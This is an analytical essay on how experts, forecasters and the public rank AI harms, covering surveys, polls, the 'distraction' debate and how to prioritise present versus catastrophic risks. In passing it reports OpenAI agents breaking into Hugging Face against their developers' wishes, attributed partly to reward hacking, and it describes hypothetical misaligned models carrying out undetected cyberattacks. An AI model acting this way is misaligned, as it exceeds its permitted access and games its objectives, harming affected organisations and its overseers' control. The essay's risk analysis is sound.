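According to the MIT AI Risk Repository website, most established approaches to risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, compares this with nuclear power and aviation in the MIT Sloan release. Engineers in those industries can base their estimates partly on records of how often components fail. The panel's figures are beliefs, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and they use 10 per cent only as a convenient reference point. Even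 so, a society with no better evidence could reasonably demand precautions based on such beliefs, particularly if the precautions are cheap.

### Who answered

Experts who complete a long survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who ignore the invitation. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their four recruitment routes. They invited 826 people through those two routes, and 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 panellists, the other 109 (40 per cent of the panel) came through the public form or professional networks.

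Saeri and colleagues accept that this could have raised the estimates, but say they needed specialists because a general forecaster would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. That reasonably justifies their choice of panel, but it doesn't show that the specialists' probabilities are accurate.

Self-selection changes the ranking only if it skews the ratings of some risks more than others. If every expert doubled every probability, the order would stay the same. But each risk had a different group of raters. People who specialise in misalignment may have chosen the field because the danger alarmed them, while people who study fraud may have come to it for other reasons, such as a job in a bank. The severity ranking could then partly reflect how worried each group of specialists is in general.

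The groups of specialists overlap a good deal. The panellists claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks on average, so many of them probably rated both fraud and misalignment. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could compare the two risks using only the people who rated both and see whether the order stays the same. The high average also suggests that, for some of the "specialists" in a given risk, it is one of several interests.

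The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was. On misalignment, one panellist expected that by 2030 the best models would reliably finish tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. This panellist thought such a model could carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure before anyone noticed its goals were wrong. Another expected many narrow systems, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, whose smaller failures would add up to economic and social damage. A third did not think AI tools could yet create their own goals.

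The last round ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the experts gave their estimates without knowing about that incident. It might have raised the panel's estimates for misalignment, since the agents acted against their developers' wishes outside the test. It might also have reassured the experts who expected worse, because people stopped the agents and the damage was limited.

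### What forecasters and other researchers expect

Forecasters have given much lower figures than the Delphi panel. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, exchanged arguments and estimated the chance of various disasters. Ezra Karger and colleagues described the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). In the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The median estimates were:

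| Catastrophe by the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The Delphi panel's 17 per cent for misalignment is almost 50 times the AI experts' figure for 2030 and 1,700 times the superforecasters'. Saeri and colleagues reply that their definition of a catastrophe is far more lenient, with a threshold of 1 million deaths compared with about 800 million in the tournament. Economic damage alone can also qualify, even if nobody dies. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005 but did more than $100 billion of damage, so a disaster of that size would be catastrophic on the Delphi scale but fall far below the tournament's threshold.

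Different definitions could explain much of the gap, but the choice of people also matters. In the tournament, the AI experts gave a chance of catastrophe by 2030 that was 35 times as high as the superforecasters', although both groups used the same definition. If the Delphi study had recruited superforecasters, its estimates would probably have been lower, even with the same scale.

It isn't obvious which group to believe. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and they underestimated AI progress. In the tournament, they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. That is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' lowest figures, though someone can predict new abilities well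 and still exaggerate the resulting harm.

Saeri and colleagues also report that their panel's estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", meaning a factor of ten. But the question they cite from Metaculus, one such platform, is different from the panel's. It is about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, which is twice the financial loss on the Delphi scale but only a thousandth of the deaths. A factor of ten is also a loose standard, by which a platform estimate of 2 per cent would agree with the panel's 17 per cent. Most governments would treat those two estimates very differently.

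A larger survey avoids some of the problems of self-selection because it also invited researchers who don't work on AI risk. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Researchers who worried about AI risk may still have been more willing to reply.

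Respondents to one question estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within the next 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4 per cent but the median was 5 per cent, because a minority of high answers raised the mean. Saeri and colleagues report means for the chance of catastrophe. If their panel's answers on misalignment were equally lopsided, the typical panellist gave a figure well below 17 per cent. The answers on fraud may have a different mix of high and low figures, so ranking the risks by median could give a different order from ranking them by mean.

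The AI Impacts survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserve. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 per cent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The Delphi panel placed false information in its top five risks by severity, and its top concerns include two related risks, large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared reality. The two groups were recruited very differently, so their agreement makes it less likely that the Delphi result depends on who happened to join the panel.

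The surveys and forecasts also cover different periods. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because it was short enough for experts to draw on visible trends but long enough for new risks to develop. In the tournament, moving the date from 2030 to 2100 made the period roughly ten times as long but raised the AI experts' estimate 34-fold and the superforecasters' more than 200-fold. Both groups evidently thought the later years were more dangerous than the early ones.

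Familiar harms would also do more damage over a longer period. If fraud cost the same every year, losses would be ten times as large over ten times as many years. According to the tournament's figures, the chance of an AI catastrophe grows faster than that. A ranking that covered the years to 2100 would probably put misalignment further ahead of fraud than a five-year ranking does, unless fraud grew just as quickly.

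## Public concern and the claim that future risks distract from present ones

How the public ranks AI harms depends heavily on how pollsters ask. People who choose from a list put impersonation and the misuse of personal data near the top, while those who answer in their own words more often mention lost skills and weaker relationships. These rankings matter because voters can press governments to act on one harm before another. They are also relevant to the long-running complaint that talk of future AI catastrophes distracts people from the harms AI already does.

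### How the public ranks the five harms

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked the public and a group of AI experts how concerned they were about each problem on the same list. The public sample was 5,410 US adults, who answered between 12 and 18 August 2024 (Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives the shares who were "extremely" or "very" concerned.

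The public and the experts were equally concerned about discrimination, with 55 per cent of each highly concerned about bias. About two-thirds of the experts were highly concerned about AI that impersonates people, the closest item to fraud, and 60 per cent about the misuse of data. The public was more concerned than the experts about both, so both ranked above bias in each group. The groups differed most over jobs, with 56 per cent of the public highly concerned and 25 per cent of the experts. They also differed over the loss of human connection (57 and 37 per cent), which overlaps with emotional dependence on chatbots.

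Pew's experts were more optimistic about AI than the Delphi panel, whose members study or manage AI's harms. Only 15 per cent of Pew's experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 51 per cent of the public. A headline about what "AI experts" fear could therefore refer to either of two quite different groups of experts.

Pew's list had no item about AI systems that pursue unintended goals, so the survey can't show where the public would have ranked that harm. Other pollsters left out different harms. ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 US adults from 9 to 13 October 2026 and asked which consequences of AI carried a "high risk". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

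- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 per cent
- many jobs disappearing: 65 per cent
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 per cent
- more economic inequality: 54 per cent
- human extinction: 33 per cent

Discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud are missing from the list. The top item, "AI hacking", is also ambiguous, since it could mean a criminal using AI or AI agents breaking in without being told to, as OpenAI's did in July. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, reported in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), 77 per cent worried about political chaos and 71 per cent about permanent job losses. Two-thirds worried about people giving up relationships for AI companions, which was the item closest to any of the five harms.

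An open question avoids this problem because people can mention anything. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). It asked the 57 per cent who rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high for their main reason. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* describes four common answers. The most common was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27 per cent), followed by damage to accurate information (18 per cent), concern about people's ability to control AI (17 per cent), and crime and other malicious uses (11 per cent).

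Neither discrimination nor privacy is among those four answers. People may still have cared about both, since each respondent could give only one main reason. The figures also exclude everyone who rated the risks lower. Those who named lost abilities and connections make up about 15 per cent of all adults (0.57 × 27). The answers about control also cover different worries. One man in this group complained that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a worry about governments as much as about the goals of machines.

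Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that, when made to choose, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Yet 73 per cent were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 40 per cent of adults (73 − 33) were therefore concerned about survival but did not choose the agents, so most people can worry about a harm even when only a minority choose it as their greater concern.

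The table compares the four sets of results for the five harms. Many of the matches are loose, because pollsters did not design their questions around these categories.

| Harm | List, August 2024: highly concerned | Own words, June 2025: main reason for rating risks high | List, October 2026: "high risk" | Forced choice, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 55% | Not among the four common answers | Not listed | Not offered |
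| Loss of privacy | Over 60% | Not among the four common answers | Not listed | Not offered |
| Fraud | More than about two-thirds, for impersonation | 11%, with other crime and misuse | Not listed | 52%, with every other harmful use by people |
| Overreliance | 57%, for lost human connection | 27%, for lost abilities and connections | 62%, for losing the ability to decide without AI | Not offered |
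| Unintended goal pursuit | Not listed | 17%, for control of AI | 33%, for human extinction | 33%, for autonomous agents |

Fraud and loss of privacy rank above overreliance in the 2024 list, but overreliance ranks well above both when people answer in their own words. This may be because a list reminds people of crimes they would not have thought of, while anyone who has watched a child do homework with a chatbot can think of lost skills without a prompt.

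Small changes of wording matter as well. Three American polls asked about human extinction or survival within about a month of one another:

- Quinnipiac: 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival.
- Public First, for Politico: 63 per cent thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.
- ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos: 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

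The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the Politico figure, which comes from a survey of 2,064 adults conducted from 13 to 15 September. In that survey, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably be "very concerned" without calling the risk "high". An advocate can therefore cite a true figure anywhere from a third to nearly three-quarters.

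### Three claims about distraction

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, similarly called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, however.

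"Distraction" could mean that more attention to speculative harms does any of three things:

- It lowers public concern about present harms.
- It lowers the money spent on them.
- It weakens regulation of them.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. Voters might worry as much as ever about biased hiring software while a ministry moves the staff who investigated it to a unit for advanced AI. Or the public might lose interest in privacy while regulators keep enforcing existing laws. An experiment with volunteers can test the claim about concern, but testing the other two requires records of budgets and laws.

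All three are also claims about cause, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds them weakest on that point. One argument it examines is that talk of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, increases hype and investment in AI and so distracts from current harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did bring in investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone gave less attention to discrimination or fraud. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could divert attention from current harms.

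### An experiment on public concern

The best direct evidence about public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

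Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

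Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment measured "capability" by asking how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed up probability and importance, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third they used all three measures.

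The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If people had a limited amount of worry, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed those ratings. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least as large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

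| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

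Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. That one suggests that a frightening story about AI may make people more worried about AI in general, rather than distract them from its present harms.

The exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three or four of those would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for multiple testing, the fall narrowly misses statistical significance.

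The third experiment's result for impact is stronger evidence because the experiment was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. It found no fall, but the published figures imply a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small fall is still possible. Hoes and Gilardi say in their results that they found no "consistent" evidence of distraction, which fits the numbers better than the denial in their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

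Participants also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi infer that people are more concerned about immediate harms. That is reasonable, but these questions don't measure worry directly, and someone can fear an unlikely event more than a likely one. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about the same. If they took extinction literally, that is surprising, and a ten-point scale may leave too little room to rate extinction above mass unemployment.

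A single session with five headlines can't show the effects of years of news coverage. Someone who reads about rogue AI every week might gradually come to think of bias as a problem of the past. The questionnaire also reminded everyone of the immediate harms by asking about them, so it could have missed people who were too distracted to think of them unprompted. An open-ended question like Pew's, asked after the headlines, would have tested this better.

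The experiment also doesn't test for distraction among the people who decide what others read about, because the researchers chose the headlines that participants saw. If an editor has room for one AI story and runs one about extinction instead of one about a biased benefits system, readers who never hear of the biased system can't become concerned about it.

### What moves people to act

People may be concerned about a harm without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

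In each of 15 questions, a person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. This method makes people choose even between messages that they might have rated equally, as "very important", on an ordinary scale. Jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk came last. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

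These scores are relative, so one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to act. A theme's score also depends on how well its three messages were written. Much of the low score for mental health came from one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and without that message the theme's average rose to about zero. None of the themes was discrimination, privacy or fraud, so the test doesn't show that these harms would mobilise more people than extinction.

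Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and want public pressure for rules that would reduce the risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* lists the Centre, the Seismic Foundation and Blue State as the organisations behind the paper. They advise starting with everyday harms and then turning public anger into support for broad measures, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which could also help against catastrophic risks. A campaign group has an interest in finding a message that works, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. But people alarmed about extinction would have little reason to invent evidence that warning about it is a poor way to win public support.

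If they are right about tactics, attention to present harms could help the people who worry about speculative ones. They admit this might fail, for example if an outcry over chatbots and children leads only to an age limit.

Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked the use of AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Other subjects may therefore draw far more attention away from AI as a whole than AI harms draw away from one another.

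### Money, laws and news coverage

Budgets are limited in a way that worry is not. A fund can't spend the same million dollars on both a study of biased lending and a study of AI systems that deceive their operators. But a growing share for speculative harms doesn't prove distraction, as an invented research fund shows:

| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | $80 million | $120 million |
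| Speculative harms | $20 million | $180 million |
| Share for present harms | 80% | 40% |

Present harms now receive half their earlier share of the funding but 50% more money. Concern about future risks drew money away from them only if they would otherwise have received more than $120 million. They might have if the fund had a fixed budget, but not if the extra money came from donors who cared only about catastrophe and would otherwise have given it to something else.

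A good test of the claim about money would use several years of grant records, sorted by harm, and an estimate of what funders would otherwise have done. For regulation, researchers would need to count proposed and enacted laws, as well as the staff and budgets of the agencies that enforce them, since laws do little without inspectors. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi include none of these data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that their finding weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Their argument concerns how institutions set their agendas and doesn't measure how much money or staff moved.

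Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether concern about future risks distracts from present ones. The drafters of the EU's code of practice dropped large-scale discrimination and kept loss of control, which looks like distraction. But the AI Act's other rules still cover discrimination, so the code alone doesn't show that Europe now does less about it.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. A narrower remit can therefore favour a familiar harm such as fraud, and this institute is hard to classify as focused on either "present" or "future" risks.

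The executive order that led the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to move away from disparate impact cases concerned civil rights law in general and was unrelated to fear of advanced AI. If enforcement against discrimination fell and spending on AI safety rose in the same year, someone comparing the two could easily conclude, wrongly, that concern about future risks had distracted from present harms.

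Harms also compete for news coverage, because a front page has limited space. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines for the view that alarming coverage of AI often follows existential-risk themes. To show that such stories displaced others, a researcher would have to count stories about each harm before and after a surge in talk of extinction. The OECD's count of incidents by theme could help with part of this, but it leaves out the wider debate about AI.

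Trippenbach and colleagues used Google searches as a rough measure of public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, but remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", previously near zero, rose at the same time. In this case a present harm drew the attention, and interest in extinction rose slightly too. But searches follow the news closely and fade quickly, so they are a poor guide to what a parliament or a research fund will do over five years.

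### After the agent incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the warnings that followed gave the public far more reason to think about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. If attention to speculative harms reduces concern about familiar ones, that concern should have fallen that autumn.

Overall opinion barely moved between March and September 2026. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55 to 53 per cent. The large rise came before the incidents. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports an increase of 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) also shows that concern was already high, with 52 per cent more concerned than excited in late June, just before the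 break-in, almost the same as in August 2024.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of people in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The September poll sampled 1,277 adults. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points. Both polls also came after the break-in, so they can't be used to compare opinion before and after it.

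None of these figures ranks one harm against another. Quinnipiac's forced choice between human misuse and autonomous agents comes closest. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. Human misuse therefore still came first after a summer of news about rogue agents, but Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier result for its question, so it is unclear whether the lead has narrowed since the spring. To find out how the incidents affected concern about the five harms, Pew could repeat its 2024 list and add an item on AI systems that act against human wishes, though the new item would have no earlier figure for comparison.

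The surveys show that people can hold both kinds of concern at once. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about 8 in 10 adults say it is extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. In Australia, both kinds of concern grew before the incidents. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that between 2023 and October 2025, the share who saw a risk of human extinction within 20 years rose from 20 to 25 per cent, and the share who thought AI creates more problems than it solves rose from 57 to 65 per cent. Different people may account for the two increases, but nationally, wider discontent with AI did not fall as fear of extinction rose.

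## Arguments about which harms should come first

People can worry about present and future harms at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide which harms to send them to first. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to name the three risks that concerned them most, two experts used nearly opposite rules to choose.

One expert chose harms that are already happening and likely to get worse. They worried about the loss of a shared reality, and about systems for court risk assessment, organ allocation and medical triage that work less well for some groups. For their remaining choice, they gave the study's number for weapons and cyberattacks but described phishing and cloned voices, so they may have meant fraud.

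The other expert chose overreliance, dangerous capabilities, and groups of AI systems whose goals drift away from what people want, because these may be impossible to reverse. They left out privacy breaches because they thought these were likely to come under control soon.

The two experts could agree on every fact about privacy breaches and still rank them differently, because one was considering the harm happening now and the other the harm that will remain after regulators and engineers have done their work. Neither rule matches the usual division into familiar and emerging harms. Overreliance, which Saeri and colleagues call emerging, could be a priority under both rules because it is already happening and may be hard to reverse.

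### The case for present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply. They call the harms of AI "real and present" and attribute them to the people and companies that deploy it. Their examples include exploited workers, stolen data and the rapid spread of synthetic media. They warn against being distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and want the law to make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

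The American health software that favoured White patients shows why this position is attractive. Researchers could identify the patients who had lost out and test a remedy, and those patients had no say in the software.

The Delphi panel's ratings support the point about power. Saeri and colleagues asked the panel how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. For nearly all 24 risks, the median expert rated people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable, but usually gave them moderate responsibility at most. One panellist wrote that these people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The panel gave the most responsibility to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, and to the developers of general-purpose AI. Because this pattern holds for future risks as well as present ones, it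 is a good reason to protect people with little power but a weaker reason to deal with present harms first.

Waiting for firm evidence also delays action on emerging harms. A government that funded only work on documented harms would have done nothing in 2022 about fraud committed with language models, which DeepMind's researchers still classed as anticipated. Not all present harms have a ready remedy, either. One panellist chose discrimination as a top concern partly because it is so hard to say who is responsible for it or find a clear solution.

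Someone who puts present harms first can reply that AI fraud was easy to foresee. Criminals had already used letters, telephones and email to deceive people, so there was good reason to expect them to use language models too. A permanent loss of control requires several steps that have no precedent. Work on present harms is also easier to learn from. If a regulator orders a company to fix biased software, people can find out within a year or two whether the fix worked. A programme to prevent a catastrophe in 2040 could run for a decade without anyone learning whether it helped.

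This reply justifies more caution about distant harms than about near ones, but it doesn't justify waiting until people have been harmed. On this view, people should sometimes act on a forecast, though how far ahead they should look remains an open question.

### The case for severe future harms

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue for early action. They warn of large-scale loss of life and of autonomous AI systems that escape human control, perhaps irreversibly. They point out that governments took decades to confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

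Much of this argument depends on whether a harm can be reversed. Parliament can amend a law against AI fraud if it fails, and the police learn from each case. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, they could not apply what they had learned. Requiring past cases before acting therefore makes little sense for a harm that could happen only once.

When harms are ranked by expected cost, the size of a possible loss can outweigh everything else. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $1 billion, and nobody can show from past cases that 1 in 10,000 is too high. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could therefore claim the same money. Early spending may also go to the wrong work, because researchers have to guess what future systems will be like.

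Past research gives some reason for optimism about those guesses. Researchers who studied reward hacking before it harmed anyone were working on a real problem. The boat-racing agent that showed this fault in 2016 was harmless, but OpenAI later blamed the same fault for much of the break-in at Hugging Face.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that governments could limit the damage from a false alarm by passing rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. These rules would depend on measuring those capabilities well, which is itself a research problem. They also wouldn't settle how much to spend in the meantime. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10 would still want very different budgets.

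### Small harms that add up

Both sides often treat present harms and future catastrophes as separate subjects. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) cites this remark as an example in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

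Writers on existential catastrophe usually imagine something sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it as "a single decisive event", and explicitly excludes a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh calls this view of AI the decisive hypothesis. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor.

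Her account has four stages. A disturbance begins, for example with a bug in one AI model. It spreads to other systems that depend on that model. Feedback then makes it larger, as when one system's error becomes another system's input. Past some threshold, a small extra push changes the whole system abruptly. One feedback loop she describes concerns privacy. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions grow weaker.

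An invented example shows why the connections matter. A bank has three safeguards against theft: its customers' data are secret, it checks callers' identities, and its staff question odd payments. In any year, each safeguard has a 10 per cent chance of failing badly if the others hold. The chance that all three fail depends on how they affect one another:

- Independent failures: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent
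- Linked failures, where leaked data raise the chance that identity checks fail to 50 per cent, and the two together do the same for the staff: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent

The link makes a total failure 25 times as likely. Someone who studied data leaks, identity checks and staff training separately could miss this.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with an imaginary 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and use networks of such devices to attack power grids. Surveillance is almost everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Loss of privacy and identity theft, which is closely related to fraud, both contribute to the crisis, though neither could cause it alone.

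But harms can pile up for a long time without a collapse, because people repair the damage. Banks refund victims, courts award compensation and engineers fix software. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but leaves it to other work to determine where the threshold lies. Her scenario also includes a large harm, bioterrorism with AI-designed pathogens. If the pathogens and the attacks on power grids cause most of the damage, the scenario gives little reason to think that ordinary fraud could lead to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications.

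Defenders of the hypothesis need to explain why people might become unable to repair the damage. Saeri and colleagues cite one possible explanation, from Jan Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual disempowerment* (2025). Ordinary people have power partly because economies and states need their labour, their thinking and their consent. Strikes, boycotts and votes may lose their force if AI replaces these, and people would then have fewer ways to put things right. One Delphi panellist similarly feared that society might depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could "just turn it off" and find the fault.

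Of the five harms, overreliance fits this explanation best, because people who stop checking AI systems also become worse at noticing other failures. Loss of privacy fits it where governments use personal data to suppress opposition. The explanation is much less convincing for a scam that ends with a refund. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some present harms deserve extra weight, but someone still has to work out which ones.

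### The size of a risk and the value of extra effort

A funder needs to know how bad a harm is and how much of it the money would prevent. In a hypothetical example, harm A is certain to cost $50 billion over five years, and harm B has a 1 per cent chance of costing $10 trillion over the same period. A fund can pay for one more programme, either one that would cut A's cost by 1 per cent or one that would cut B's expected cost by 0.2 per cent. B's expected cost is twice A's, but the programme for A would prevent $500 million in expected costs, compared with $200 million for B.

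| | Harm A | Harm B, 1% chance | Harm B, 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if it happens | $50 billion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected cost | $50 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Share removed by the programme | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Expected saving | $500 million | $200 million | $1 billion |

At a 1 per cent chance, B is twice as large a risk as A, but the programme saves more if the fund spends it on A. At a 5 per cent chance, the order reverses. The two uses are equally good at 2.5 per cent:

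- 0.025 × $10 trillion × 0.002 = $500 million

Nobody can confidently tell a 1 per cent chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from a 5 per cent chance. The figure of 0.2 per cent is just as doubtful. If the programme instead removed 0.5 per cent of B's expected cost, it would save $500 million even at a 1 per cent chance, the same as for A.

The example also shows a problem with dividing effort in proportion to expected harm, which Saeri and colleagues say ISO 31000 advises. At a 1 per cent chance, B would receive twice as much money as A, even though the next programme would do more good if it addressed A.

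A fund that starts with A need not keep spending on it. The first programme would probably deal with the easiest cases, so a second one of the same size might remove only another 0.3 per cent of A's original cost, or $150 million. Spending the second budget on B would then be better, because it would save $200 million. The harm that should come first may therefore not be the one that should get most of the money.

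The expert who left out privacy breaches was in effect judging how much extra effort would add, which is less if other people are going to fix most of the problem anyway. Another panellist used the same reasoning to choose the loss of human agency, because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years, when there might still be time to avoid the worst outcomes. Both choices depend on forecasts of what everyone else will do, and acting on such forecasts can make them wrong. If every funder left privacy to the regulators, and governments then cut the regulators' budgets because nobody seemed worried, the breaches would continue.

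A calculation in dollars also counts each dollar lost equally, whoever loses it. A fund might reasonably prefer saving $200 million for people who would otherwise lose their homes to saving $500 million for large banks. This is one way to defend giving priority to people with little power, as Gebru and her co-authors do, even when another programme would save more money.

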